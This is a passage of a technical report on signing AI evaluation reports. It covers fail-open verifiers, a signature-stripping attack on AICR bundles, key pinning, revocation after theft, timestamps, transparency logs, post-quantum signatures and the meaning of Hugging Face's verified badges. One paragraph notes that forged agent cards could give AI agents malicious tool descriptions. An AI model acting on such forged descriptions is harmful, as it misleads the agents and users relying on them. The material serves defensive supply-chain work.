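| Genuine, 93.0% | Verified for Harbor Lab (0) | No anchor (12) |
| Altered to 99.0%, old signature left in place | Invalid (10) | No anchor (12) |
| Altered to 99.0% and re-signed with sk_F | Invalid (10) | No anchor (12) |
| Altered to 99.0% with the signature deleted | Unsigned (11) | Unsigned (11) |

Without an anchor, the software cannot tell the genuine report from the re-signed one, so it gives both the same result. The three unsuccessful outcomes have separate codes because the buyer should respond to each differently. If a report is invalid, the buyer should keep the file and ask Harbor Lab about it. If it is unsigned, the buyer should ask for a signed copy. If there is no anchor, the buyer needs to get the key and has no grounds yet for suspecting anyone.

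Abak draws a similar distinction in AIREP, the protocol for recording decisions by AI systems. FAILURE means a check ran and failed. WITHHELD means a required check could not run because the operator's input was missing or malformed. CAVEAT is a warning attached to a result that otherwise stands. The rule is that "an unevaluated prerequisite is never a pass". If the verifier cannot check who signed a record, the record stays at the lowest assurance level and the result lists the missing checks.

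This distinction is easy to get wrong, even for the people who define it. Joel Hillier wrote an independent AIREP verifier and ran it on 18 test cases with expected results. Its results matched in 17. In the other case, the operator no longer accepted the signer's key, so the program skipped the signature check and reported NOT_EVALUATED, but the expected result was PASS. Abak reports that the project's records treat the expected result as the mistake.

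### When the exit code contradicts the message

If a pipeline reads only the exit code, a correct message on the screen does not help. GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command checks attestations, which are signed statements about software, such as how it was built. NIST's *CVE-2025-25204 Detail* (2025) reports that in versions from 2.49.0 up to but not including 2.67.0, the command could return zero, the exit code for success, when there was no attestation. An attacker could use this to get malicious software through any system that relied on the exit code.

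GitLab's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) gives a narrower condition for the bug, which arose only if the software had an attestation of a different type from the one the user requested. The tool then printed a verification failure but returned an exit code of zero, which signals success. A person would have seen the failure, but an automated deployment would have continued. A release gate that used this command to check for a signed test result could therefore have passed a model that had only a signed build record.

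Cosign had a related fault more recently. One of its commands could report "Verified OK" for an attestation of the wrong type or one with malformed contents, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39395* (2026). This happened because the command mishandled errors for older bundles and skipped the type check for newer ones. A developer can guard against such bugs by testing the verifier on a file for each row of the table above and comparing the exit codes as well as the messages.

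The program that calls the verifier can also fail open. NVIDIA publishes an example script that guards against this in pipelines that check test evidence with its tool AICR. The script deletes any old result file before it starts, so that an earlier success can't be used as the current result. It treats a missing result or an unrecognised code as a failure. If the verifier could not reach the evidence, for example because a server was down, the script stops the pipeline but advises a retry instead of rejecting the evidence.

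If the gate reopens the report after the check, another program could have replaced the file in between. AICR's verifier reads its list of file digests only once for this reason. The buyer's gate should likewise read the refusal rate from the bytes the verifier has just checked.

### Reporting consistency without "verified"

Users without a key may still want to know whether a download is damaged. A verifier can offer to check the signature with the embedded key, as long as it does not present the result as verification. For the re-signed report, it might print this:

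```
NO ANCHOR: no trusted key for "Harbor Lab".
The signature matches the key in the file, but anyone can make
such a file. Signer unknown.
```

The exit code should still be 12. If it were zero, a programmer could add this option to get past an error in a pipeline, and the pipeline would then accept any re-signed report.

Tsyrulnikov's draft requires a similar separation. Its verifier can check the receipt alone or also check evidence that the signing key belongs to software in a protected area of a processor. The result must show whether the verifier confirmed only the receipt or both, and nobody may present or record the simpler check as proof of where the software ran. AIREP labels records that pass only its consistency checks "AIREP-Core". People outside the project could easily misread "Core", and "signer unknown" would be clearer to a buyer.

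The message should also not offer to trust the key in the file. A prompt such as "Trust this key for Harbor Lab?" would lead hurried users to pin the developer's key.

### AICR's default trust level

AICR shows how a sensible-looking default can leave room for signature stripping. Its command `aicr verify` checks deployment bundles, the configuration files for a computing cluster, and gives each bundle one of four trust levels:

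| Level | What the command found |
|---|---|
| verified | The file digests match, the bundle's signature is valid, a second signature shows that NVIDIA built the copy of AICR that made the bundle, and there is no external data |
| attested | The digests match and the bundle's signature is valid, but the second signature is missing or the bundle uses external data |
| unverified | The digests match, but there are no signature files |
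| unknown | The digests are missing or wrong, or a signature is present but fails |

By default, the command requires the highest level that the bundle could reach. The software works out that level from the bundle's contents, according to NVIDIA's *verifier* (2026), the documentation for this part of the code. If the bundle has no signature files, the highest level is "unverified", so deleting those files lowers the requirement.

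Under these rules, an attacker who can edit a signed bundle can do the following:

1. Change a file in the bundle.
2. Compute the file's new digest and put it in the list of digests, `checksums.txt`.
3. Delete the two signature files.

The list of digests does not include the signature files, so it is still complete without them. The altered bundle reaches "unverified", now the highest level it can reach, and the default check passes. If the attacker had left the old signature in place, it would not have matched, and the bundle would have failed.

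NVIDIA chose this default so that the command would not fail bundles deliberately left unsigned. AICR signs bundles only when the user asks. The default is convenient for someone checking their own files, but it is a poor choice for a release gate that receives bundles from others, because it lets the supplier decide whether the gate requires a signature.

The setting that prevents the attack is `--min-trust-level verified`, which fixes the required level regardless of what the bundle contains. `--min-trust-level attested` also rejects a bundle without signatures, and is meant for bundles that use external data. Neither setting chooses the signer, so the user should also name the expected creator:

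```
aicr verify ./my-bundle --min-trust-level verified \
    --require-creator ci@buyer.example
```

NVIDIA is much stricter with the test evidence it collects from others. Its *Evidence Ingest (GP2)* describes a pipeline that never checks a signature without specifying the expected identity. The checking step has no permission to write to the results store, so a malicious file that took control of this step could not add results directly. Another part of the system uses the verified signer to classify evidence as coming from NVIDIA or from outsiders, and the person who starts the process cannot set this classification. The pipeline also refuses evidence whose signer is named in a separate file, because its verifier cannot check that kind yet.

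### Blocked work and disabled checks

The strongest practical argument against failing closed is that a check may fail because of a fault in the verifier. In March 2024, Sigstore published new root data that older versions of Cosign could not use, and checks of genuine files began to fail. The maintainers of Home Assistant, a home automation system, therefore turned off verification in their build tool. GitHub's *Disable cosign signature verification* explains that this was temporary and let them build a release with a newer Cosign.

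They did it by deleting the expected identity from the configuration. The tool failed open, skipping the check when the identity was missing. An accidental deletion would presumably have disabled the check too.

Users of aqua, a tool that installs command-line programs, had the same problem. In GitHub's *Upgrade Cosign to v2.0*, a contributor suggested disabling Cosign until a new version of aqua came out. Both projects needed a way to keep working, but while the check was off, it could not have caught a forged file. An attacker who can cause such failures might do so and wait for people to disable the check.

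Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this in another principle, that protection has to be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. A verifier therefore needs an error message that explains what is missing and how to get it, and an exception that is narrower than turning off the check. For example, the buyer's software could let a manager approve one report by its SHA-256 digest until the end of the week, with a name and a reason in the log. The exception would not cover a different file supplied later by the developer, because its digest would not match. The software should still show the approved report as unverified, because the approval does not establish who signed it.

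### Gradual adoption and Red Hat's audit mode

A buyer who already works with many evaluators cannot reject every unsigned report from the first day, because some evaluators will not have started signing. The buyer can begin with a warn-only period, in which the software runs every check and records failures without blocking any reports.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes such a period for agent cards, files in which AI agents describe themselves to other agents. A forged card could redirect traffic or give an agent malicious descriptions of its tools. Red Hat's software Rossoctl, which manages agents on computing clusters, can check whether an expected automated process signed a card. In audit mode, it checks every signed card and records any failure in the logs and the card's status, but still lets cards that fail become active.

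Audit mode shows administrators which genuine cards would fail, so they can fix their signing processes before enforcement begins. Anyone who reads the logs may also find evidence of an attack. But audit mode does not block forged cards, and other agents may act on one before anyone notices the warning.

With audit mode off, Rossoctl blocks cards whose signatures fail verification but still accepts unsigned cards. Red Hat reasons that an unsigned card comes from a team that has not started signing, which is different from a signed card that fails the check. That is true of honest teams, but an attacker who can replace a stored card can also remove its signature, and Rossoctl cannot distinguish the result from a card that was never signed. An administrator who checks the card's status might notice that it no longer has a verified signature.

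To adopt signatures gradually without leaving this gap, a buyer can set the rule separately for each evaluator. Suppose Harbor Lab signs its reports and Quill Testing does not yet. The buyer pins pk_H and from then on rejects any unsigned report in Harbor Lab's name. A member of staff sees Quill Testing's reports marked "unsigned" and decides whether to rely on them. When Quill Testing starts signing, the buyer pins its key and applies the strict rule to it too. After that, only a change to the buyer's configuration can relax the rule.

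The buyer should also keep the reports it accepted during a warn-only period. Once it has pinned pk_H, it can rerun the verifier on those that carry Harbor Lab's name. If the developer's re-signed report of 99.0% is among them, that report will fail verification, and the buyer can find out which decisions relied on it.

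## How can keys be replaced or revoked while old reports stay checkable?

The most serious objection to pinning is that pinned keys become outdated. Harbor Lab may have to replace its key because the algorithm is ageing or because someone has stolen the private key. If the buyer still pins only the old key, its software will reject the lab's new reports and, after a theft, accept reports forged by the thief. But the buyer can't delete the old key, because it needs that key to check old reports. The buyer therefore needs a list of keys for each signer, with the period in which it trusts each one, and evidence of a report's age that doesn't come from the signer.

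### Why browsers gave up on pinning

Web browsers tried pinning on a large scale and dropped it. A browser normally accepts a website's certificate if any of many certification authorities has signed it, so one hacked authority can endanger every site. In 2011, Google built a list of permitted keys for its own sites into Chrome. That August, Chrome warned a user in Iran about a false certificate for Google's sites, which an intruder had obtained by breaking into the Dutch authority DigiNotar. The certificate would have passed the ordinary check. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

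RFC 7469, an internet standard published in April 2015 by the Google engineers Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, extended pinning to any website. The site sent the browser digests of its keys and specified how long to remember them. On later visits, the browser refused to connect unless the site's certificate chain contained one of those keys. The site also had to name at least one backup key it was not yet using.

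Site owners could easily lock out their own visitors. If an owner lost the pinned keys or switched to an unpinned one, returning visitors could not connect until the pins expired. The owner could not send a correction because the browser had to connect to receive it. Smashing Magazine, a publication for web designers, shut out returning readers this way in 2016. An intruder who briefly controlled a server could also pin their own keys and demand a ransom for them.

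Palmer, one of the standard's three authors, announced in October 2017 that Chrome intended to remove the feature. His reasons were low adoption, the difficulty of choosing safe pins and the risk of hostile pinning. Chrome removed it in early 2019 and Firefox a year later. The DigiNotar case is good evidence for pinning, but the success was due to Chrome's built-in list. Google controlled both the browser and the sites, so it could change them together.

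A buyer of evaluations is closer to Google's position than to an ordinary site owner's. The buyer sets its own pin, so if Harbor Lab changes its key without warning, the buyer's staff can call the lab and correct the pin. Lockout becomes a risk again if a supplier builds Harbor Lab's key into verification software that its users never update, and hostile pinning becomes a risk again if the software automatically adopts whatever key it finds on the lab's website. The buyer also has more to lose by giving up pinning than browsers did, because they could fall back on certification authorities. A buyer who deletes pk_H without replacing it can no longer attribute Harbor Lab's reports.

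### A theft found three months late

Suppose Harbor Lab's key has the following history:

```
12 March       Harbor Lab signs the 93.0% report on Model M with sk_H.
9 June         A thief copies sk_H from a server.
3 July         The developer of Model M, who now has sk_H, signs a report
               of 99.0% and dates it 12 March.
15 September   Harbor Lab discovers the theft.
```

Both reports carry the same date, and Verify returns true for both under pk_H. The signature covers the date field, but this only shows that someone holding sk_H wrote "12 March". Chueayen makes the same point about receipts for AI decisions, where the issuer chooses the timestamp and a key compromised in a later year casts doubt on receipts that appear older.

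The buyer could simply reject everything signed with sk_H, which would throw away years of genuine reports, or accept reports dated before June, which would let in the forgery. Abak chooses the strict option for AIREP. If the verifier's operator has revoked a key, a date written by the signer cannot restore the records signed with that key. Accepting those records as historically valid would require an independently authenticated time.

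A buyer that received the March report in March may already have that evidence. If its own log contains the report's digest and a date before the theft, the buyer can keep relying on its copy. A regulator who first sees the report years later has no such log.

The buyer also needs a cut-off date, which should be the last date the key was known to be safe. If the server's records show only that nobody had touched the key up to 31 May, the cut-off is 31 May, and the buyer should trust signatures made with sk_H only if it has evidence that they existed by then. Investigators usually won't be able to identify the actual date of the theft, 9 June. The date the lab discovered the theft, 15 September, is too late because the thief had been able to sign for three months by then.

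### Independent timestamps

A timestamping authority is a service that signs statements about when it received a digest. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines the usual procedure. In March, Harbor Lab would have done this:

1. Sign the report and compute the SHA-256 digest d of the whole file, including the signature.
2. Send d to the authority, which doesn't need to see the report.
3. Receive a token containing d, the time and a serial number, signed with the authority's private key.
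4. Store the token with the report.

The buyer recomputes the file's digest and compares it with the one in the token. The buyer then checks the token's signature using the authority's public key, which the buyer has pinned separately. If the token's time is 12 March, the signed report existed by that date, when only Harbor Lab had sk_H. The developer can get a token for the forgery only in July or later, whatever date the forged report carries.

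The digest has to cover the signature as well as the result. Otherwise the developer could write the false report in March, get a timestamp for the unsigned text, and add a signature in July once it had the key.

A token gives only the latest possible time of signing. If Harbor Lab signs in March but doesn't request a token until August, the report falls after the cut-off even though it is genuine. The lab therefore needs to request the token as soon as it signs. With a last safe date of 31 May, the buyer's software would reach these results:

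| Report | Date in the file | Independent time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, 93.0% | 12 March | 12 March | Accept |
| Forged, 99.0% | 12 March | 3 July, or none | Reject |
| Genuine, signed during the theft | 20 July | 20 July | Reject until signed again |
| Genuine, but never timestamped | 12 March | None | Reject until signed again |

Harbor Lab can restore trust in the last two by checking them against its own records and signing them again with a new key. This works only if the lab still exists and the thief can't alter its records.

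The authority is another party to trust. A dishonest authority, or anyone who steals its key, can issue a token in July with a March date. Requiring tokens from two unrelated authorities makes this harder.

### Transparency logs and inclusion proofs

A transparency log is a public record. Anyone can add entries, but nobody should be able to change or remove them. Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for website certificates, took over part of pinning's role in browsers. It helps a site's owner find out about a false certificate, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one.

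The log arranges its entries in a tree of digests. Suppose it has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and Harbor Lab's signed report is entry 2. Each entry has its own digest, h0 to h7. The log hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, then repeats this with the resulting digests until only one is left, called the root. The digest h01 covers entries 0 and 1, and h4567 covers entries 4 to 7.

To prove that the report is in the log, the operator gives the buyer three digests: h3, h01 and h4567. The buyer computes the rest:

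```
h2     = H(0x00 || signed report)
h23    = H(0x01 || h2 || h3)
h0123  = H(0x01 || h01 || h23)
root   = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

If the result equals the log's published root, the report is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from combined digests, so nobody can present one as the other. Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the proof, so a log with about a million entries needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

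To fit the 99.0% report into the same tree, the developer would have to find a collision in the hash function, because the digests must lead from the altered file to the published root. But the buyer has to use a root from before the cut-off. The log signs each root together with the number of entries and the time, so a proof against the root of 12 March shows that the report existed then. If the developer had added the report in July, it would still have a valid proof against today's root.

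The log can also reveal a theft sooner. If buyers accept only logged reports, the developer has to log the forgery to use it. Harbor Lab can search the log for signatures made with its key, so it would find one on 3 July that it didn't make and learn of the theft ten weeks earlier. This works only if log entries identify the signing key and someone at the lab checks them.

A dishonest log operator could show the buyer one tree and Harbor Lab another, or rewrite the tree and date the new root to March. Logs therefore provide consistency proofs, which show that an older tree is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. Independent witnesses can check these proofs and sign the roots they have seen. Abak's highest assurance level, AIREP-Witnessed, uses a similar idea for chains of records. The witness signs the latest record's digest, the chain's length and the time, so that nobody can later cut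 off the end of the chain unnoticed. The witness's identity and key must differ from the producer's. Because one person can hold several keys, the verifier must also have explicitly accepted the witness as independent.

Chueayen's format includes a simpler measure, an optional field in which each receipt can give the digest of an earlier one. If Harbor Lab's April report contains the digest of its March report, a buyer who saved the April report before June can tell which March report is genuine. But because the field is optional, a thief can issue a report outside the chain, and only someone who follows the whole sequence is likely to notice.

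### Planned replacement

When Harbor Lab replaces a key that nobody has stolen, the old key can introduce the new one. The lab generates a second pair, sk_H2 and pk_H2, and signs a statement with sk_H:

```
{"type": "key replacement", "signer": "Harbor Lab",
 "new_key": "pk_H2", "valid_from": "1 January"}
```

The buyer checks this statement with pk_H, as it would check a report, and pins pk_H2. This is the handoff rule from the logic of Lampson and colleagues, in which a key that already speaks for Harbor Lab appoints another. The buyer keeps pk_H to check older reports. Since those checks require only the public key, Harbor Lab should destroy sk_H once it stops using it, so that nobody can steal it later.

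This method doesn't work once Harbor Lab's key has been stolen, because the thief can also sign a replacement statement. It helps a little if the buyer's software waits 30 days before trusting a new key, which gives Harbor Lab time to notice a false statement and warn its buyers.

Announcing a revocation is easier than announcing a new key. If the buyer receives a notice, signed with sk_H, that the key is no longer safe, either Harbor Lab wrote it or someone else has the key, and the buyer should stop trusting the key in both cases. Harbor Lab can prepare this notice in advance and store it safely in case it loses sk_H. But the buyer has to get the last safe date from a source that a thief doesn't control, because a thief could sign a notice with a late date to protect forged reports.

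### Several root keys and a threshold

The Update Framework, a design for protecting software updates, uses one set of keys to sign files and another, the root keys, to sign the list of valid keys. Holders keep the root keys offline, and any change to the list needs signatures from a minimum number of those keys, called the threshold.

Harbor Lab could give root keys to three staff members and set the threshold at two signatures. The buyer pins the three public keys once. Version 1 of the lab's root file lists pk_H as the key for evaluation reports. In September, two of the key holders sign version 2, which withdraws pk_H and lists pk_H2 instead. A thief who has only sk_H cannot make this change.

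Suppose the chance of a thief getting any one root key in a given year is 1%, and the thefts are independent. The chance of the thief getting at least two of the three is:

```
3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298
```

That is about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single key. Harbor Lab can also lose one root key and still replace it. The calculation means little if all three keys are on the same server, because one break-in would expose them all.

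The root keys need replacing too. In The Update Framework, a new root file must carry enough signatures from both the old and new sets of root keys. A buyer whose software has been off for years can start from the version it already has and check each later version in turn. The files also expire, so someone between Harbor Lab and the buyer could withhold version 2 only until version 1 expires. After that, the software won't continue without a newer file.

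Archived reports require one addition. An updater needs only the keys that are valid now, since nobody wants to install last year's software. Harbor Lab's root file has to keep the old keys as well, with the last safe date for each:

```
pk_H     evaluation reports    trusted if signed by 31 May
pk_H2    evaluation reports    trusted from 16 September
```

### The DNS root key change

The largest example of a planned key replacement comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC uses signatures to protect the directory against forgery. Resolvers, the computers that look up names, can check these signatures by following a chain that ends at the key for the root of the directory. Each resolver that does this has the root key pinned as its trust anchor.

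IANA publishes the DNSSEC root key, and its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how resolvers learn a new one. Many detect the new key in the root zone, signed by the current key, and automatically trust it after observing it for long enough. Software suppliers also distribute the key with their regular updates. A resolver that was switched off throughout the changeover would need such an update.

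The first replacement of the root key was due in October 2017, seven years after the root was first signed. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the operators postponed it for a year because a new feature that let resolvers report which keys they trusted gave confusing results. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, while others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, possibly because several machines shared an address. The operators used the delay to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not added the new key. After the change in October 2018, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign of a significant number of users with lasting problems.

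The next replacement took eight years, although Wessels and Arends describe an original plan to replace the key every three years. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives a key's intended lifetime as about five years. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies at which trusted representatives meet to use the root key. In 2023, the operators generated a new key but had to abandon it because the devices protecting it were nearing the end of their supported life. They generated its successor, KSK-2024, the following year and published it in the root zone in January 2025, giving resolvers 21 months to add it to their trusted keys.

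The change took place on 11 October 2026, as planned. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's internet domains, ICANN announced four days later that the switch was complete. ICANN had also received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them.

*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from Domain Brief, a German newsletter on internet domains, describes two such cases. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so email was stuck. A user of an ASUS router found that its software had only the old key. These are individual forum posts, and the newsletter reported no known major disruption, but they show the expected failure, in which a device with an outdated pin rejects genuine data. The device's owner may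 not know that it contains a pin.

The operators plan to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. They are scheduled to delete it on 29 April 2027 and generate the next key a day later, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

Harbor Lab's task is easier than the DNS operators' because it can ask each of its 50 buyers whether they have pinned the new key. But it is also harder because buyers have to keep pk_H for as long as they keep the reports. Resolvers can forget the old key, since DNS signatures are valid only for a short time and the operators keep replacing them. Both DNS root changes were planned, with the old key still safe. They are good evidence that a well-announced replacement can work across the whole internet, but they didn't test how the operators would respond to the theft of a key.

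### When the algorithm ages

If a company has to keep a report for ten years, the signature algorithm protecting it may become insecure in that time. A practical way to forge signatures under that algorithm would have much the same effect as the theft of every private key used with it. Anyone could sign a report as Harbor Lab and date it to a year when the algorithm was secure, and the lab would have no break-in to detect.

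An independent timestamp also keeps old reports checkable after a signature scheme fails, as long as someone obtains it before the failure. Suppose Harbor Lab signs a report in 2026 with scheme A, an authority issues a timestamp token for the signature in 2028 with scheme B, and scheme A fails in 2033. In 2036, the token still shows that the signature existed in 2028, when nobody could have forged it. Before scheme B weakens, an archive can get a new token, made with scheme C, that covers the report, its signature and the old token. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must hash the complete files again with a new one. A new timestamp on the old digest would not help, because a forger might find a different file with that digest.

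Quantum computers threaten Ed25519, which is one reason to plan for replacing keys while keeping old reports checkable. Chueayen expects SHA-256 digests to remain useful for detecting changes to old records under known attacks. An inclusion proof consists only of digests, so a buyer who has an authentic copy of the log's old root, perhaps from a printed newspaper, can still use the proof after the log's signature scheme has failed.

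### ML-DSA and the announcements of late 2026

ML-DSA is a signature scheme that NIST standardised in August 2024 to resist quantum computers. It relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Leaving out the compression that the real scheme uses, it works like this:

```
Public key:   A and t = A·s1 + s2       s1 and s2 are secret and small
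Sign:         choose a random y and compute w = A·y
              c = H(message, leading digits of w)
              z = y + c·s1              the signature is (c, z)
Verify:       A·z − c·t = w − c·s2
```

A is a large table of numbers, and s1 and s2 are lists with small entries. Without s2, anyone could compute s1 from the public key by ordinary algebra, but the errors that s2 adds make this very hard. The verifier can compute the left side of the last line from public values. Since c and s2 are small, this value has the same leading digits as w, so the verifier can hash those digits with the message and check that the hash equals c. The signer starts again with a new y whenever z might reveal something about s1 or the leading digits would not match.

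ML-DSA's drawback is the size of its keys and signatures. In its smallest version, a public key takes up 1,312 bytes and a signature 2,420, compared with 32 and 64 for Ed25519. The extra size hardly matters for an evaluation report, but it might for a system that signs every model response.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One presents a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-DSA that becomes faster than earlier methods as the problems grow very large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the papers do not break lattice-based cryptography. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, at the sizes people use, the new method is slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.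 A review group of 21 independent cryptographers advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards.

The papers still affected Anthropic's long-term view. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company calling the result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in structured lattices, which ML-DSA uses. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

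On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public and report that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They have brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027 and will finish migrating critical systems earlier.

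The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so nobody can tell from the statement whether a particular older signature scheme is affected. Evaluators can still prepare. Harbor Lab could sign each new report with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. The buyer's configuration would need to require both signatures to be valid, because if it accepted either one alone, a forger would have to defeat only the weaker scheme. For reports already in the archive, Harbor Lab can get timestamps from an authority that signs with a post-quantum scheme.

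MeriTalk reports that US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists quantum-resistant signatures for firmware, the software built into devices, among the agency's priorities, because such signatures may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The agency also wants systems whose algorithms can be replaced. A verifier of evaluation reports can meet that demand without letting a report choose its own algorithm, because the buyer adds the new key and its algorithm to the configuration and closes the old entry with a last safe date.

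## Which AI evaluation systems sign their results, and what do their checks establish?

The large cloud companies' evaluation services do not sign their results. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, marks some results as verified but gives buyers no documented way to check the mark themselves. A few smaller tools produce signatures that anyone with the right key can check, though most leave users to find the key themselves.

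For each system, we examine what the signature covers, who makes it, where the verifier gets its trust anchor, and what happens if the verifier has none.

### Services that do not sign

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used documentation, most of it saved on 22 May 2026, to compare what four large AI providers offered. Three had a service for evaluating models (Amazon's AWS Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI's Evals), but none signed its evaluation results. The finding is weaker for Amazon because Ansari examined its documentation in less detail. OpenAI's service was due to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later.

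A customer who logs in to Google's service and downloads a result has good reason to believe it came from Google. But if the customer sends the file to a buyer, the buyer has no signature to check, so a developer could change 93.0% to 99.0% in the file without generating a key.

Some of these providers already sign other data. Anthropic signs the records of Claude's reasoning that it returns to customers, so its servers can recognise them when a customer sends them back. Google does the same for Gemini, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Each provider checks its own signatures, and Ansari notes that this doesn't give third parties proof of where the data came from.

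Ansari considers ordinary evaluation reporting deployable now but places "cryptographically attestable" results among those needing roughly five to ten years of research. That timeline seems right for a mathematical proof that a large model produced the reported answers, because such a proof would still take far too much computation. It is too pessimistic for a plain signature on the report, which some of the tools below already produce.

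The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP), a proposed common interface for testing AI agents, doesn't sign its reports either. Its software starts an agent, gives it tasks and checks its answers, the tools it used and the evidence it offers for its decisions. The software then writes reports in JSON and HTML. Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who handles these reports could edit them, and they plan to add digests of the test definition, the agent version and the model identifiers, as well as a separate signature over the report. They have not yet specified who would sign or how a verifier would get the key.

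The missing signature matters less within a single pipeline, because ECP itself stops the build when an agent fails a test. But another ECP command compares saved reports and can stop a build if the pass rate has been falling, so someone who can edit those files could hide a decline by lowering the earlier pass rates.

### Hugging Face's verifyToken and badges

Hugging Face stores each model in its own repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes, and keeps evaluation scores there in small text files. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the benchmark, the task within it and the score in each file. Anyone can propose a score for any model through a pull request, a suggested change that the repository's owner can accept or reject.

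The file can also contain a `verifyToken`, which Hugging Face describes as cryptographic proof of an auditable evaluation. The site displays up to four badges next to a score:

| Badge | Hugging Face's condition | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| verified | The token is valid, and the evaluation ran in HF Jobs with Inspect | Hugging Face vouches for where and with what software the test ran |
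| community | The score is in a pull request that is still open | Somebody proposed the score, and the model's owner has not merged it |
| leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark's dataset | Which benchmark the score is for |
| source | The file links to logs or another outside source | The submitter supplied a link |

HF Jobs is Hugging Face's service for running programs on its computers, and Inspect is an open-source evaluation tool. The verified badge depends on where the test ran, and the person who started the test may well be the model's developer. The developer of Model M could get the badge by running a public benchmark in HF Jobs, but Harbor Lab could not get it for a careful test on its own machines.

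The token is older than the current system. Hugging Face used to run an automatic evaluator. In the message *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, its bot offered to add tokens to a model's existing results and asked the owner to accept so that the results would stay listed as verified. Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* describes the token in that older format as a JSON Web Token, which many websites use for logins. Users were not supposed to fill in the `verified` field, because Hugging Face computed its value.

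Hugging Face can check the token, but its documentation includes no public key or procedure that would let anyone else do so. It also doesn't list the fields that the token covers. If the token did not cover the score, someone could copy the token from one result to another. A sample token in Hugging Face's library code has a header that specifies "HS256", which means HMAC with SHA-256. If the real tokens used HMAC, outsiders could not check them without Hugging Face's secret key. But the sample is poor evidence of how the live system works, because programmers often copy such samples from elsewhere.

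The reader's trust anchor is therefore the Hugging Face website, which the browser authenticates when it connects. A program that downloads the score file can't verify the score just by finding text in the `verifyToken` field, since anyone can type text there. If the token is missing, the score still appears, but without the badge.

A known tool and a public benchmark make a test easier to repeat, but somebody still has to repeat it and get a similar score to show that the result can be reproduced. When the current system launched, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) claimed more than the badge's condition establishes, announcing that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". The later documentation claims less, presenting verified scores as a step towards Hugging Face's goal of a fully reproducible standard.

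### What the source field adds

The optional `source` field can contain a web address, a display name and a Hugging Face user or organisation. Whoever writes the file chooses all of these values, so the field does not prove where a score came from. If Harbor Lab's refusal test were a registered benchmark, the developer of Model M could enter a score of 99.0, put "Harbor Lab" in the name field and link to its own page. Hugging Face's library requires a link whenever there is a name, but does not check whether the link matches the name.

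A link can still help if it leads to Harbor Lab's own website and the reader already knows that site, because the reader can compare the score with the one published there. The website then serves as the anchor, and going there directly would have worked just as well.

EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies results from the Every Eval Ever collection and adds a link to the full record. The link in its example leads to the current version of the record, so the content could change while the link stays the same. A link to a fixed version, or a digest of the record next to the link, would prevent unnoticed changes.

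The full record still helps readers understand a score. The coalition, a group of institutions working on how people report evaluations, cites two reported scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8. Differences in evaluation settings can cause gaps like this. The copying tool flags a conflict when a model already has a different score for the same task, but a conflict alone doesn't show whether either score is false.

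The model's owner also has some control over which scores people see. Hugging Face lets an owner remove a disputed community score by closing the pull request, so the developer could take down Harbor Lab's 93.0% without forging anything. Benchmark maintainers can hide a whole model from their benchmark's leaderboard.

### EvalEval's verified mark

The EvalEval Coalition displays results on its site, Evaluation Cards, and marks some as verified. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, a result gets the mark if someone submits it through a Hugging Face account associated with the organisation. The mark is meant to indicate that the numbers come "straight from the source".

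This is close to attribution, whereas Hugging Face's badge concerns the place and method of the test:

| Result | Hugging Face's badge | EvalEval's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor Lab tests on its own machines and submits through its organisation's account | No | Yes |
| A stranger runs a benchmark in HF Jobs, gets a valid token and submits through a personal account | Yes | No |
| A developer tests its own model at home and submits through the company's account | No | Yes |

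The last row shows that EvalEval's mark is not evidence of independent testing. The site separately divides results into those from the model's developer and those from others. The EvalEval Coalition tells developers that a category with only their own results is a visible blind spot.

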